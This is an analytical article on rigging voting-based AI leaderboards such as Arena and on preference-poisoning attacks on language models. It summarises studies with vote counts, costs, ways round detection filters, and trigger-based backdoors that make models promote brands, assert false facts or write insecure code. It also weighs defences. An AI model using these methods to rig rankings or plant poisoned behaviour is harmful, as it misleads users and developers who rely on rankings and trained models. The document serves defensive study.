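Bettors have a direct financial interest in Arena's scores because some prediction markets settle on them. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*, a page that tracks such markets, lists one on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's leaderboard with at least 1,530 points. People had traded $77,500 on it.

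Political groups and sellers care less about which model ranks first than about the content of models' answers. A party might vote for answers that favour its position, and a company for answers that recommend its product. They would have to vote on answers about particular subjects rather than for a particular model, and they would gain only if a developer trained on the votes.

### Organised voting that people have observed

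In 2009 *Time* magazine let visitors to its website vote on the world's most influential people. Users of the forum 4chan put its founder, Christopher Poole, in first place with 16,794,368 votes. They also arranged the names below his so that the first letters of the top 21 spelled a private joke. Scripts cast many of the early votes. *Time* then added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block scripts, but volunteers solved the puzzles by hand and kept the names in order.

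Reddit's voting system has a similar weakness. In *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (2018), Carman and colleagues experimented with artificially raising threads' scores to make them more visible. The ranking formula Reddit once published helps explain why early votes are valuable. It used the logarithm of a post's score, so going from 1 net vote to 10 lifted a post as much as going from 10 to 100, or being 12.5 hours newer. Honest readers may then add their own upvotes, as they did in Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment.

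No brigade has been publicly confirmed to have changed the ranking on an AI arena. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which members of the Chatbot Arena team helped to write, reports that Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard as of January 2025. An anonymous Reddit user has claimed to have moved the ranking with a script and won money by betting on the result. The platform replied that its protections would filter out such votes, and nobody has independently confirmed either account. Only the platform can see the voting records that would show whether an attack happened, and a confirmed attack would embarrass it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

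Dishonest voting has happened on a smaller scale. The voters banned from the Basque arena, for example, wanted prizes and were not trying to promote a model. Developers can also raise their scores without false votes, through the private testing that *The Leaderboard Illusion* described.

### What a false vote is worth

A Bradley–Terry score depends on a model's odds of winning, which are its wins divided by its losses. If its rivals' scores stay the same and its opponents are about equally strong, false wins raise a model's score on the arena scale by

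174 × ln(1 + false wins / real wins).

If a model has won half of its 4,900 votes, 250 false wins would bring it to 2,700 wins in 5,150 votes, or 52.4%. The formula gives a gain of about 17 points. Adding 250 false losses instead would lower its score by the same amount.

A 17-point difference was large on Arena's text leaderboard for 12–18 October 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published. Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, 18 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. 13 points separated second place from tenth, and adjacent models in that group were at most 3 points apart.

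Whether 250 votes could change the order depends on how many votes the target already has. The table applies the formula to five models from that week, assuming each had won half of its battles.

| Model and place | Votes | Gain from 250 false wins | False wins needed for 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 8th for coding | 911 | 76 points | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 1st for text | 4,892 | 17 points | 145 |
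| Claude Opus 5.5, 2nd for text | 6,272 | 13 points | 186 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 9th for text | 14,694 | 6 points | 435 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 10th for text | 66,315 | 1 point | 1,965 |

These figures are rough. Leading models probably win more than half of their battles, and at a 60% win rate an attacker would need a fifth more false wins than shown. The differences between rows are far larger than that. On the coding leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol was 17 points behind the leader, and about 47 false wins would close that gap.

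Margins of error offer only partial protection against manipulation. IT之家 says readers should treat models as tied when their scores differ by less than the margin of error, so a 3-point change near the top would not help an attacker. But the margin for Gemini 4 Argon was only ±9 points, so a 17-point shift would look like a real difference.

New models are also easier to manipulate because Arena, which picks the models for each battle, tends to pick newly released ones more often, so an attacker doesn't wait as long for the target to appear. The effect of the false votes fades as honest ones arrive. Once the model with 250 false wins has 40,000 honest votes, its advantage is only about 2 points, but by then the launch publicity is over and any bet on the model's first score has paid out.

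Changing the ranking of individual answers and comments takes even fewer votes. In the Reddit thread about sugar in recipes, two comments had 15 and 14 upvotes, so two false upvotes for the second would put it ahead. It would need 88 to overtake the comment with 101 upvotes. On an arena, most pairs of answers get only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so that person alone decides the result.

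### Finding the right model

Voters in the *Time* poll could see the candidates' names, but an attacker on an arena has to recognise a model from its answer before voting for it.

Researchers have fairly often managed to identify which model wrote an answer, using software they trained or adapted. Huang and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024. With the most suitable prompts, their software could distinguish a chosen model's answers from the other models' answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models. Naming the model outright is harder. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had to pick one of 25 models and were right about 79% of the time. They also collected 360 answers from three models through Chatbot Arena itself and identified 328 (91%).

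Fleisig and colleagues used simpler methods that did not need special prompts. Their identifications were correct more than 80% of the time for models with public weights, but only somewhere above 40–50% of the time for proprietary models.

A developer has an advantage in recognizing its own model's answers because it knows more than anyone else about how that model writes. Chatbot Arena blocks the crudest approach by discarding votes on answers that contain a model's name. These tests all used models that are now old, and models may have become easier or harder to recognize since.

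### Two simulations on 1.7 million votes

Both main studies of vote rigging used copies of Chatbot Arena's past votes, so neither affected the real leaderboard. The researchers warned the platform in the summer and autumn of 2024, before publishing.

Huang and colleagues used 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise left without voting. To push a model down, the attacker voted against it instead. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

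| Change in rank | False votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's figure of roughly a thousand votes is therefore about right for moving a model one or two places near the top. The last column is a better measure of the effort. If 129 models come up equally often, each appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or 1.55%, and the attacker has to abandon nearly all the others.

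The count of 696 false votes may also be too low. It is almost exactly 1.55% of 45,000, so it apparently covers only battles in which the target really took part. If the attacker also mistakes another model for the target 5% of the time, he casts more than 2,000 additional votes for the wrong models. Those votes mostly add noise, but a platform that looks for suspicious behaviour would see them.

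Min and colleagues found a way to use the battles that this attacker abandons. A Bradley–Terry fit connects all the scores, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank. Suppose the target is 2 points behind model B, which has won half of its 10,000 votes. Sixty false votes against B lower its score by about 2 points and bring it level with the target, even though none of those votes involved the target.

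An attacker can vote in every battle, choosing whichever result helps the target most. In a test where the attacker could see the models' names, 20,000 false votes raised six small open models by about 10 places on average. Voting only for the target raised them 4 places over the same number of battles.

The method also worked under less favourable conditions. Min and colleagues tested one version for an attacker with the full record of past votes and another for an attacker with only the public scores. The public-scores version raised the target by 8 places when a tenth of the battles remained anonymous and by 6 when half did. It raised the target by 6 places even when the target never appeared in a battle. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place.

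In the study's most realistic test, with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and real recognition errors, the target model rose by about 5 places when the attacker had the past votes and 3 when the attacker had only the scores. Voting only for the target gained less than 2 places, even with perfect recognition. Publishing the votes lets outsiders check a leaderboard, but it also gives attackers better information.

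Min and colleagues say that hundreds of false votes can improve a model's rank. They count every battle, whereas the thousand votes in Huang and colleagues' study include only battles with the target and correspond to tens of thousands of battles overall. Part of the difference comes from the choice of targets. Min and colleagues mostly promoted models around 92nd place, where a few extra points can move a model up several places, and their figure of hundreds presumably refers to the smallest improvements.

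The newer simulation by Fleisig and colleagues suggests that the larger number is more typical. It used about 100,000 votes on 55 models and also let the attacker vote in every battle. Moving a model up two or three places took up to 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. With 10,000 false votes, one strategy lifted models by up to 20 places. A simpler strategy, voting for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker model, lifted 15 models into the top five.

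They also found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Two percent of 1.7 million votes is 34,000, close to the 45,000 battles Huang and colleagues needed to move a model from second place to first. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Its coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used.

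This scaling describes a typical model in each dataset. The millions of votes on other models do little to protect a new model with 4,892 votes, so the table of October's scores is a better guide to the fewest votes an attack would need. Even without an attacker, deleting less than 0.3% of the votes can change the leader on most platforms, according to The Decoder.

None of these simulations included a platform trying to stop the attack. They measure how many false votes must be counted to move a result, not how many an attacker would have to submit to get that many past screening.

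### Brigades that vote honestly

A group can also move a ranking with sincere votes by choosing which prompts to submit. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the language in which each model did best against its rivals, then added battles in that language, using visitors' real votes. With up to 10,000 added battles, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place through Hungarian prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 38th to 23rd through Croatian ones. For some models, 500 prompts were enough to change their rank.

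An attacker can favour a target model without recognising any of the models, by choosing a subject or language that suits the target and then voting for whichever answer is better. Hungarian speakers who happen to like a model could have the same effect without intending it. Checks on individual voters would not detect a problem, because each vote is honest.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. That would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from changing the overall result, but it could make small groups easier to manipulate. Some of the roughly 40 languages in their data had only about 20 battles. If every language had equal weight, someone could control about a fortieth of the score with a few dozen false votes in one of them. An operator would have to limit the weight of groups with few votes.

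### Matching defences to attacks

Platforms defend themselves by making false votes harder to cast or by trying to remove them. The table lists the main methods and the burden each places on honest voters.

| Defence | Attack it answers | Evidence of its effect | Cost to honest voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | One person with many accounts | Makes each extra account cost something | Some visitors leave or behave differently |
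| Bot checks | Voting by script | Volunteers got past one by hand in the *Time* poll | A delay before voting |
| Rate limits | Thousands of votes from one account | Forces the attacker to use more accounts | Loses votes from the most active visitors |
| Rejecting repeated prompts | Reusing prompts that reveal the model | Raises the attacker's costs, by an estimated $2.20 a prompt | Loses votes on common questions |
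| Suspending voters who repeat one choice | Abstaining or declaring a tie unless the target appears | Cut the gain in rank by 80% | Small if the limit is 100 repeats |
| Comparing voters with the average | Random votes on other models | Catches random voters, misses those who copy the ranking | Flags some people with unusual tastes |
| Discarding unlikely results | False wins by weak models | Cut a 10-place gain to 6 | Loses honest votes for underdogs |
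| Reading-time floors | Rapid clicking | Slows each account down | Loses votes from fast readers |
| Attention checks | Clicking without reading | Doesn't stop attackers who read | Takes up visitors' time |

Chatbot Arena already had bot checks, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users when Huang and colleagues published their study, and was adding logins and a further CAPTCHA. Without such defences, they estimated, the attack would cost about $440, which is the price of preparing the software that recognises the target. With them, the cost becomes

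number of accounts × price of an account + number of actions × cost per action + cost of the software.

A limit on votes per account increases the first term. Users in the 1.7-million-vote dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so an attacker who wants to cast 20,000 votes and look like an average user would need about 5,700 accounts. Asking for a phone number for each account makes this expensive for the attacker, but most honest visitors already have one.

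A limit on votes per user can be set too low. If Chatbot Arena had accepted only one vote from each user, it would have kept 477,322 of the 1,670,250 votes, or 29%. A daily limit would lose far fewer votes because users could return the next day, but so could patient attackers. Huang and colleagues mention the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would restrict up to half of all honest users.

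Rejecting repeated prompts increases an attacker's cost per action. At $2.20 a prompt, the 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second place to first would cost $99,000. Rejection does little to stop an attacker who can recognize a model by a hidden mark in its answers. It also removes honest votes, since by LMArena's count about 30% of the prompts in any month are not new. Giving repeated prompts less weight, rather than rejecting them, would lose less of the information in those votes.

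### Why suspicious voters are hard to pick out

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears, and abandons the other battles or marks them as ties, leaves a pattern the platform can detect. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, the platform ignored a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row, which removed most of the attacker's gain. But the attacker can avoid triggering this rule by voting at random in the other battles.

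Statistical tests can catch random voters because honest people mostly prefer the better models. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely each user's choices would be for someone with typical preferences, and flagged users whose choices were in the least likely 1%. An attacker who follows the public ranking in all battles without the target escapes this test too. Min and colleagues' attacker voted falsely in every battle and was easier to catch. When the attacker instead cast about 20% of votes normally, detection fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

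A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest users also causes problems on a large site. Among 477,322 honest users, it would flag about 4,800. If there were also 100 attackers and the test caught all of them, only about 2% of the flagged users would be attackers. Banning everyone flagged would mostly punish honest people with unusual tastes, so operators need further evidence, such as many accounts voting for the same model within a few hours.

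Huang and colleagues also tried publishing slightly wrong scores. This exposes attackers who vote according to the false ranking, since honest visitors vote on what they read. Larger errors catch more attackers but also mislead everyone who uses the leaderboard more.

Another method examines the votes instead of the voters. Min and colleagues discarded a vote if past scores gave the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attacker still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter. The filter could also make the rankings much less accurate. If one model wins 75% of its battles against another in honest voting, the filter discards the other 25%, and the stronger model appears to win every time. It would also take longer to recognize that a model had improved, because its first wins would look suspicious.

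### Screening a small arena

Reading-time floors slow people down more than they slow programs. With a floor of 30 seconds, 20,000 votes take 167 hours on one account, but less than two hours on 100 accounts voting at the same time. Attention checks don't stop a committed volunteer, who can read both answers carefully and then vote for the wrong one. Both methods mainly improve the quality of honest voting.

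Screening can also remove a lot of votes. RSI Arena's screening, which included a reading-time check, discarded 23% of the ordinary votes in its first stage and 9% in its second, and nobody knows how many of those votes were honest.

Such losses matter more in a small arena. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) describes an arena where visitors choose which of two texts reads more like mass-produced AI writing. The arena checks that visitors are human, sets a minimum reading time, and limits how fast and how many times each visitor can vote. Even with these safeguards, the researchers found the result too noisy to interpret, with only 142 to 181 recorded comparisons for each of the 18 models.

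SlopBench also updates its ratings after every vote, as chess rating systems do. A win over an equally rated model adds 16 points, so one false vote that passes the checks moves a model's rating about as much as 250 false votes would in a Bradley–Terry fit where the model has 4,900 votes. Later votes partly undo the change.

In the formula for false wins, the attacker's gain depends on the ratio of false wins to real ones, so screening helps only if it removes a larger share of the false votes than of the honest votes. In the example with 4,900 honest votes and 250 false wins, suppose a check removes 23% of the honest votes. If it also removes half of the false votes, the attacker's gain falls from 17 points to 11. If it removes only a fifth of the false votes, the platform loses 1,127 honest votes and the attacker's gain rises slightly, to 17.5 points.

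An attacker with enough money can avoid most of these checks by paying real people to vote. At a minute each, 20,000 votes take about 333 hours, which would cost $5,000 at $15 an hour. Huang and colleagues accept that a platform can do little to stop someone who hires many users. The platform can limit the damage by collecting more honest votes on a new model before publishing its score. If a model's first score is based on 20,000 votes instead of 4,900, the same 250 false wins raise it by about 4 points instead of 17.

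## How false votes change the trained model

The effect of false votes on a leaderboard fades as honest votes arrive, but a model trained on false votes keeps what it learned from them until the developer retrains it. Preference poisoning means placing false or selected votes in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may want the model to recommend a product, repeat a false claim or write insecure code. These changes may not affect the model's rank, so a developer who watches only the leaderboard could miss them.

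### What an attacker can control

An attacker's power depends on how much control they have over the prompts, the votes and the text of the answers, and on how much of the data they supply. Arena visitors and people who click a thumbs-up in a chat product choose both the prompt and the vote. The models write the answers, although a prompt can push them towards particular words. Neither kind of user can change other people's votes. Their share of the data depends on how many votes they can cast and how many the developer keeps.

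Forum users have more control over the text, because they write the comments as well as vote on them. A group could post a comment praising a product and upvote it until it enters a dataset as the preferred answer. Hired annotators usually can't choose the prompts or write the answers, but each may judge thousands of pairs. Many poisoning studies assume that attackers can do things no public voter can, such as rewrite other people's answers or reverse any votes they choose in the dataset.

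### An attacker with only prompts and thumbs

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, is the study closest to the position of an ordinary user. Its attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers. His prompts lead the model to make a false statement some of the time, and he gives those answers a thumbs-up, which turns the model's own text into a false training example.

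The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers using Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, the method for single ratings. They poisoned 200 of the ratings, a number one person could produce in an afternoon, and took the rest from an ordinary public dataset. They then questioned the trained model without the attacker's special instructions.

One false claim was that an invented animal, the wag, lives in Africa. In a multiple-choice test with two options, the model picked this claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the test question. Guessing would give about 50%, so the weaker attack mainly made the model unsure. The model chose false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% after it. The high starting figure suggests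 that the model was already unreliable on such questions.

The attack on code taught the model to write code that doesn't check whether a website's security certificate is genuine. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended coding tasks.

False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. When the researchers asked what a wag is without offering options, the model still answered from its earlier knowledge, even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. With half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does than to make it assert something new. The attack was also weaker under DPO, where the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They call these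 effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below the earlier 51%.

A commercial pipeline differs from this experiment in several ways. The model had only seven billion weights, and training took less than an hour on one chip. The researchers assembled the ratings instead of submitting them through a live product, so the attack didn't have to get past any abuse filter. They also trained the model on ratings alone, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs signal was one of several rewards. Hillel and colleagues accept that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. Their experiment shows that prompts and thumbs can be enough to poison a model, but not how often such an attack would work on a commercial one.

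When the researchers mixed in 100 ordinary ratings for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, which is worrying even for large products. They think the attack's success depends mostly on the number of poisoned ratings, because those all push the model the same way, while ordinary ratings are about other subjects and barely counteract them.

### Attackers with more power

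Earlier experiments gave the attacker more control and found larger effects. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker reverse existing votes but not write any text. They reversed 0.3% of the votes, or roughly 90, in a set of about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers were. The attack was meant to promote the answer that an unpoisoned reward model had scored lowest. The poisoned model scored that answer above all the others.

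The attack also affected the language model trained by RLHF. The model chose the attacker's answer 93% of the time with 1% of votes reversed and 99% of the time with 5% reversed, compared with less than 1% without an attack. These figures come from a single run. In some simulated robot tasks, the attack succeeded only just over 50% of the time with 10% of votes reversed.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker add whole comparisons, including the text of the answers, to make a model mention a name such as Coca Cola or Pfizer favorably or unfavorably. They added 3,500 comparisons to the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes (1% of its size) and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). The language model was also trained to imitate some of the added answers before reward training began.

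In each of three rounds, the model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks that aimed for praise, at least 95% of the final answers contained it, but negative mentions were harder to produce.

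*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models under an attacker who edits both prompts and answers. The attacker adds a fixed trigger phrase to the poisoned prompts, so that the trained model misbehaves when the phrase appears and otherwise seems normal. In one attack, the researchers poisoned 3% of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data to make models mention names such as Tesla or Trump. Averaged over four names, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family, so size does not reliably protect a model.

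The other attack poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities, to make answers worse on one of those qualities. When the trigger appeared, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores fell by no more than 12.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Share of data poisoned | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | 10% of 2,000 ratings | Choice of an invented fact rose from 5% to 51–65%; insecure code in 60% of coding answers |
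| Wu and colleagues | Votes on existing pairs | 0.3% for the reward model, 1–5% for RLHF | Worst answer got the top reward; the model chose the attacker's answer 93–99% of the time |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added answers and the votes on them | 1% and 4.6% of comparisons | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and votes | 3% and 5% | Mentions of a name rose by 0.7 to 82 points; helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 |

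We can't rank the attacks by these figures, because each study measured success differently. All the studies used models that are now old and small, and the largest had 32 billion weights.

Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of the planted name rises roughly exponentially with the poisoned share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but their fitted curve suggests that very small shares don't. For mentions of Trump by Qwen-1.5-14B, if the fit uses natural logarithms, poisoning 0.1% of the data multiplies the frequency by only 1.2, while poisoning 3% multiplies it by more than 200. The effect of share seems to conflict with the MIT finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but this test can't separate the two because they rose together.

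*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how to calculate the fewest votes an attacker has to reverse to steer a reward model to a chosen target, and uses this method to reduce the number of reversed votes that existing attacks need.

### How 0.1% of votes can become a majority

Methods built for random errors rely on correct votes outnumbering wrong ones on every topic the model learns. A small attack can break this condition on a single topic.

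Suppose a dataset has a million votes, and 250 of them are honest votes about whether a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The accurate answer gets 200 of these and a reassuring but false one gets 50. An attacker then adds 1,000 votes for the false answer. These make up about 0.1% of the dataset but 80% of the 1,250 votes on this topic.

The accurate answer's share on the topic falls from 80% to 16%, and its score lead changes from +1.39 to −1.66. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, perfect training would make the model give the accurate answer less than one time in ten million. In practice, the model's earlier knowledge and honest votes on related medicines would reduce this effect somewhat, as the experiments with the wag suggest.

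The remedies for careless voting do little against this attack, and some make things worse. Robust DPO assumes that votes are flipped at the same rate everywhere. If the developer correctly sets that rate to 0.1%, the correction changes the accurate answer's estimated share from 16.0% to 15.9%. Methods that treat agreement with other voters as a sign of reliability would rate the attacker as reliable, because his votes agree with 84% of those on the topic, while an honest vote for the accurate answer agrees with only 16%. A method that drops votes to which the model assigns a low probability would drop the honest ones.

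Experiments confirm the weakness. When Fu and colleagues tested the attack that makes answers worse, the average loss was 30.0 points under ordinary DPO, 28.6 under robust DPO and 22.7 under identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO less prone to fitting individual votes too closely. Wu and colleagues tried removing unusual votes, removing votes that the reward model fitted badly, and adding random noise to the labels. None had a significant effect on the language-model attack, even though it had reversed only 0.3% of the votes.

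They attribute this to the dataset, which contained few prompts and many nearly identical answers. The attacker controlled most of the evidence about answers close to his target by reversing the votes on them. Arena visitors write more varied prompts, but that may not prevent the attack, because an attacker can pick a subject that hardly anyone else asks about.

### What theory can guarantee

Some error is unavoidable whenever an attacker can alter a fixed share of the votes. Suppose he can change 2% of them, and the developer sees two answers tied at 50% after an unlimited number of votes. The honest result could have been 52–48 for either answer. No method can tell these two cases apart, so any estimate of the honest share must be off by at least two points in at least one of them. Collecting more votes doesn't reduce this error if the attacker can still change 2% of them.

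Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved how well a developer can do despite such attacks. They assume that the attacker sees the whole dataset and can change a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the answers. They also assume that the developer knows ε and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

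The method searches for the reward function that best explains a fraction 1 − ε of the votes and ignores the rest. It then trains the model with a procedure that can tolerate corrupted data. This guarantees a limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one, and how tight that limit is depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible answers.

| What the data cover | How the limit on the error grows | Effect of cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% |
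|---|---|---|
| Every kind of answer | A little more slowly than ε | About six times smaller |
| What a good model would write, measured by a coverage ratio | √ε | About three times smaller |
| What a good model would write, measured by a relative condition number | ε to the power ¼ | Less than twice as small |

These limits are upper bounds, so they don't prove that errors this large must occur. The bounds don't fall to zero while ε is positive, no matter how many votes the developer collects.

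The guarantees are weak on a rare topic because few votes cover it. In the first row of the table, the limit on error is also divided by a measure of how thoroughly the data cover every kind of answer. If almost nobody votes on a certain medicine, that measure is tiny and the limit is large. The method could even discard the honest votes in the example above. With ε at 0.1%, it may ignore about 1,000 votes, and ignoring the 200 honest votes for the accurate answer would leave only votes for the inaccurate one.

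With a newer defence, the developer can calculate before training how much damage each vote could do if it were false, without trying to identify the false votes. The defence relies on a result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) about a simplified form of DPO, in which the model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. In this form, reversing a vote shifts the correction to the weights by an amount that does not depend on what the model has learned so far.

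Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the K votes with the largest possible impact, where K is the maximum number of votes the attacker could have reversed. A softer version keeps these votes but gives them less weight. The remaining error comes from losing the honest votes among those removed and from the false votes among those kept.

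Their general formula for the largest possible error never gives a tighter limit for trimmed data than for ordinary DPO. Without any defence, the attacker can shift the average correction by at most the sum of the K largest impacts divided by the number of votes. The formula for trimmed data contains this same sum plus two further terms. Trimming can still help in practice if the removed votes would have affected the model in much the same way as the others. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods. In their experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had reversed high-impact votes. A false vote between two similar answers has a low impact score, so trimming will usually keep it.

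### Limiting each user's influence

A developer can also limit how many votes each user can cast on a topic. In the medicine example, the attacker needs 151 false votes to overturn the honest result of 200 to 50, so he needs 151 accounts if each user gets one vote. The 200 poisoned ratings in the MIT experiment would take 40 accounts under a limit of five ratings per user.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the work over many people. The safety dataset they used is part of a collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If each person could supply only ten judgements, the same four could contribute at most 40. Wu and colleagues did not test this recommendation by training models with and without such a limit.

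Limiting votes per topic restricts honest visitors less than limiting total votes, since few people have reason to vote fifty times on one medicine. But the developer has to group the prompts by topic, and an attacker can vary the wording so that the software splits one topic into several. The limit also fails on a site such as compar:IA, which can't recognise users who return in a new session.

Wu and colleagues also recommend collecting several votes on each pair and using the majority. This could be a strong defence if the site assigns pairs to voters at random, because attackers could no longer choose where to vote. If attackers cast 5% of all votes and five randomly chosen people judge each pair, attackers would hold a majority on about one pair in 860. They could change the result on more pairs than that, since honest voters also disagree, but they couldn't concentrate their votes on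 one medicine.

Collecting five votes per pair of answers would require a different kind of arena, since at present usually only the person who wrote the prompt votes. It would take five times as much effort, and four of the five voters would have to guess what that person wanted. These drawbacks are acceptable for factual questions, but for a personal request the prompt writer's vote may be more informative than the other four.

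### Adding trusted data

Mixing public votes with trusted ones helps only if the trusted votes are about the topic under attack. If the developer hires judges who choose the accurate answer about the medicine 95% of the time, it needs 945 of their judgements to restore that answer's majority despite the 1,000 false votes. It needs 95 if each trusted judgement counts ten times as much as a public vote.

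That would cost little if the developer knew which topic to protect. In the example, honest visitors cast only 0.025% of their votes on this medicine, so 100,000 trusted comparisons with the same mix of topics would include about 25 on it. The money is better spent on subjects that someone has a reason to attack, such as medicines, elections and well-known brands. The dilution test at MIT supports this, since 100 ordinary ratings for every poisoned one did not remove the effect.

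Trusted data can also serve as a separate check. Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to choose among answers from their poisoned language model. In the early rounds it picked few of the answers with the planted name, although the language model had written some. Once most answers contained the name, it picked them too. The researchers recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least using different sources for the reward model's data and for the answers the language model imitates.

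Their results suggest that this separation offers some protection even if the reward model is poisoned. An attack on the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the name in more than about 5% of its answers, because training can't select an answer that the model never writes. A well-known brand is therefore more exposed than an invented animal. The estimate comes from one language model and six names, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere.

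### Comparing the model before and after

Average test scores are a poor way to detect poisoning. The reward models in *Best-of-Venom* predicted ordinary votes with about 72% accuracy on Anthropic's data and 73% on the Reddit data, both with and without the attack. In the medicine example, even if the reward model gets the topic completely wrong, its accuracy on honest votes falls by only about 0.015 percentage points.

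The developer has to compare the old and new models' answers prompt by prompt. This makes a broad attack easy to spot, such as one that leads the model to praise the same company in 95% of its answers, which the developer can detect by counting company names.

For a narrow attack, the choice of test prompts matters a great deal. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from honest visitors has a 78% chance of containing nothing about the medicine. If the developer instead samples the prompts behind the training votes, the chance falls to 29%, because the attacker has made his topic five times as common there. Sampling 5,000 of these prompts reduces it to about 0.2%.

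Testing a model on its training prompts also helps to detect triggers. The models that Fu and colleagues poisoned mostly behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary test questions would have missed the fault. Nobody can test every possible phrase, but the poisoned prompts already contain the trigger. When the poisoned prompts were marked with the years 2024 and 2025, the models generalised and gave less helpful answers to prompts marked 2026 and 2027 as well.

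A changed answer doesn't prove an attack, since training is meant to change answers. The developer has to check whether the new claim is true and whether its support came from many independent users or from a cluster of new accounts. If the records link each vote to a user and a training run, the developer can remove the suspicious votes and train again. Without such records, the only quick remedy is to restore the earlier model, which also discards what the new model learned from honest votes.

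## Aggregation rules that resist manipulation

A developer can screen votes to keep false ones out of the data, and use corruption-robust training to limit the damage from those that get in. The developer could also combine the votes so that nobody gains by casting a false one. Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if no voter can get a result they like better by voting against their real view, whatever the other voters do.

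Such a rule would deal with brigades and also with ordinary visitors, who may vote against their second choice to help their first. No check on accounts or reading times would catch these visitors.

### Ranking a rival last

In the five-voter example, the colour R wins the Borda count although three of the five voters like B best. Two of those three can change the result by ranking R last, below a colour they like less.

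| Voters | Honest ranking | Submitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Two | R, G, B | R, G, B |
| One | B, R, G | B, R, G |
| Two | B, R, G | B, G, R |
| Borda totals | R 7, B 6, G 2 | B 6, R 5, G 4 |

Visitors to an arena don't submit rankings, but the same lie works with pairwise comparisons. If the two voters choose G whenever they see R against G, R's share of that pair falls from 100% to 60% and its average share from 70% to 50%. B's average stays at 60%, so B overtakes R even though the two voters lied only about a pair that doesn't include B. An and Du list this as an open problem in training on human preferences, because annotators can gain by misreporting when the training amounts to a Borda count.

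The lie does little harm here, because B is the Condorcet winner and the majority gets the colour it wanted. The lie also takes coordination, because R and B tie at 6 points if only one voter lies.

Insincere voting can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose three voters each have a different favourite among three good answers, and a fourth answer is useless. Each voter ranks their favourite first and puts the useless answer second to hurt the favourite's rivals. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the useless answer wins with 6 points, because no good answer can get more than 5.

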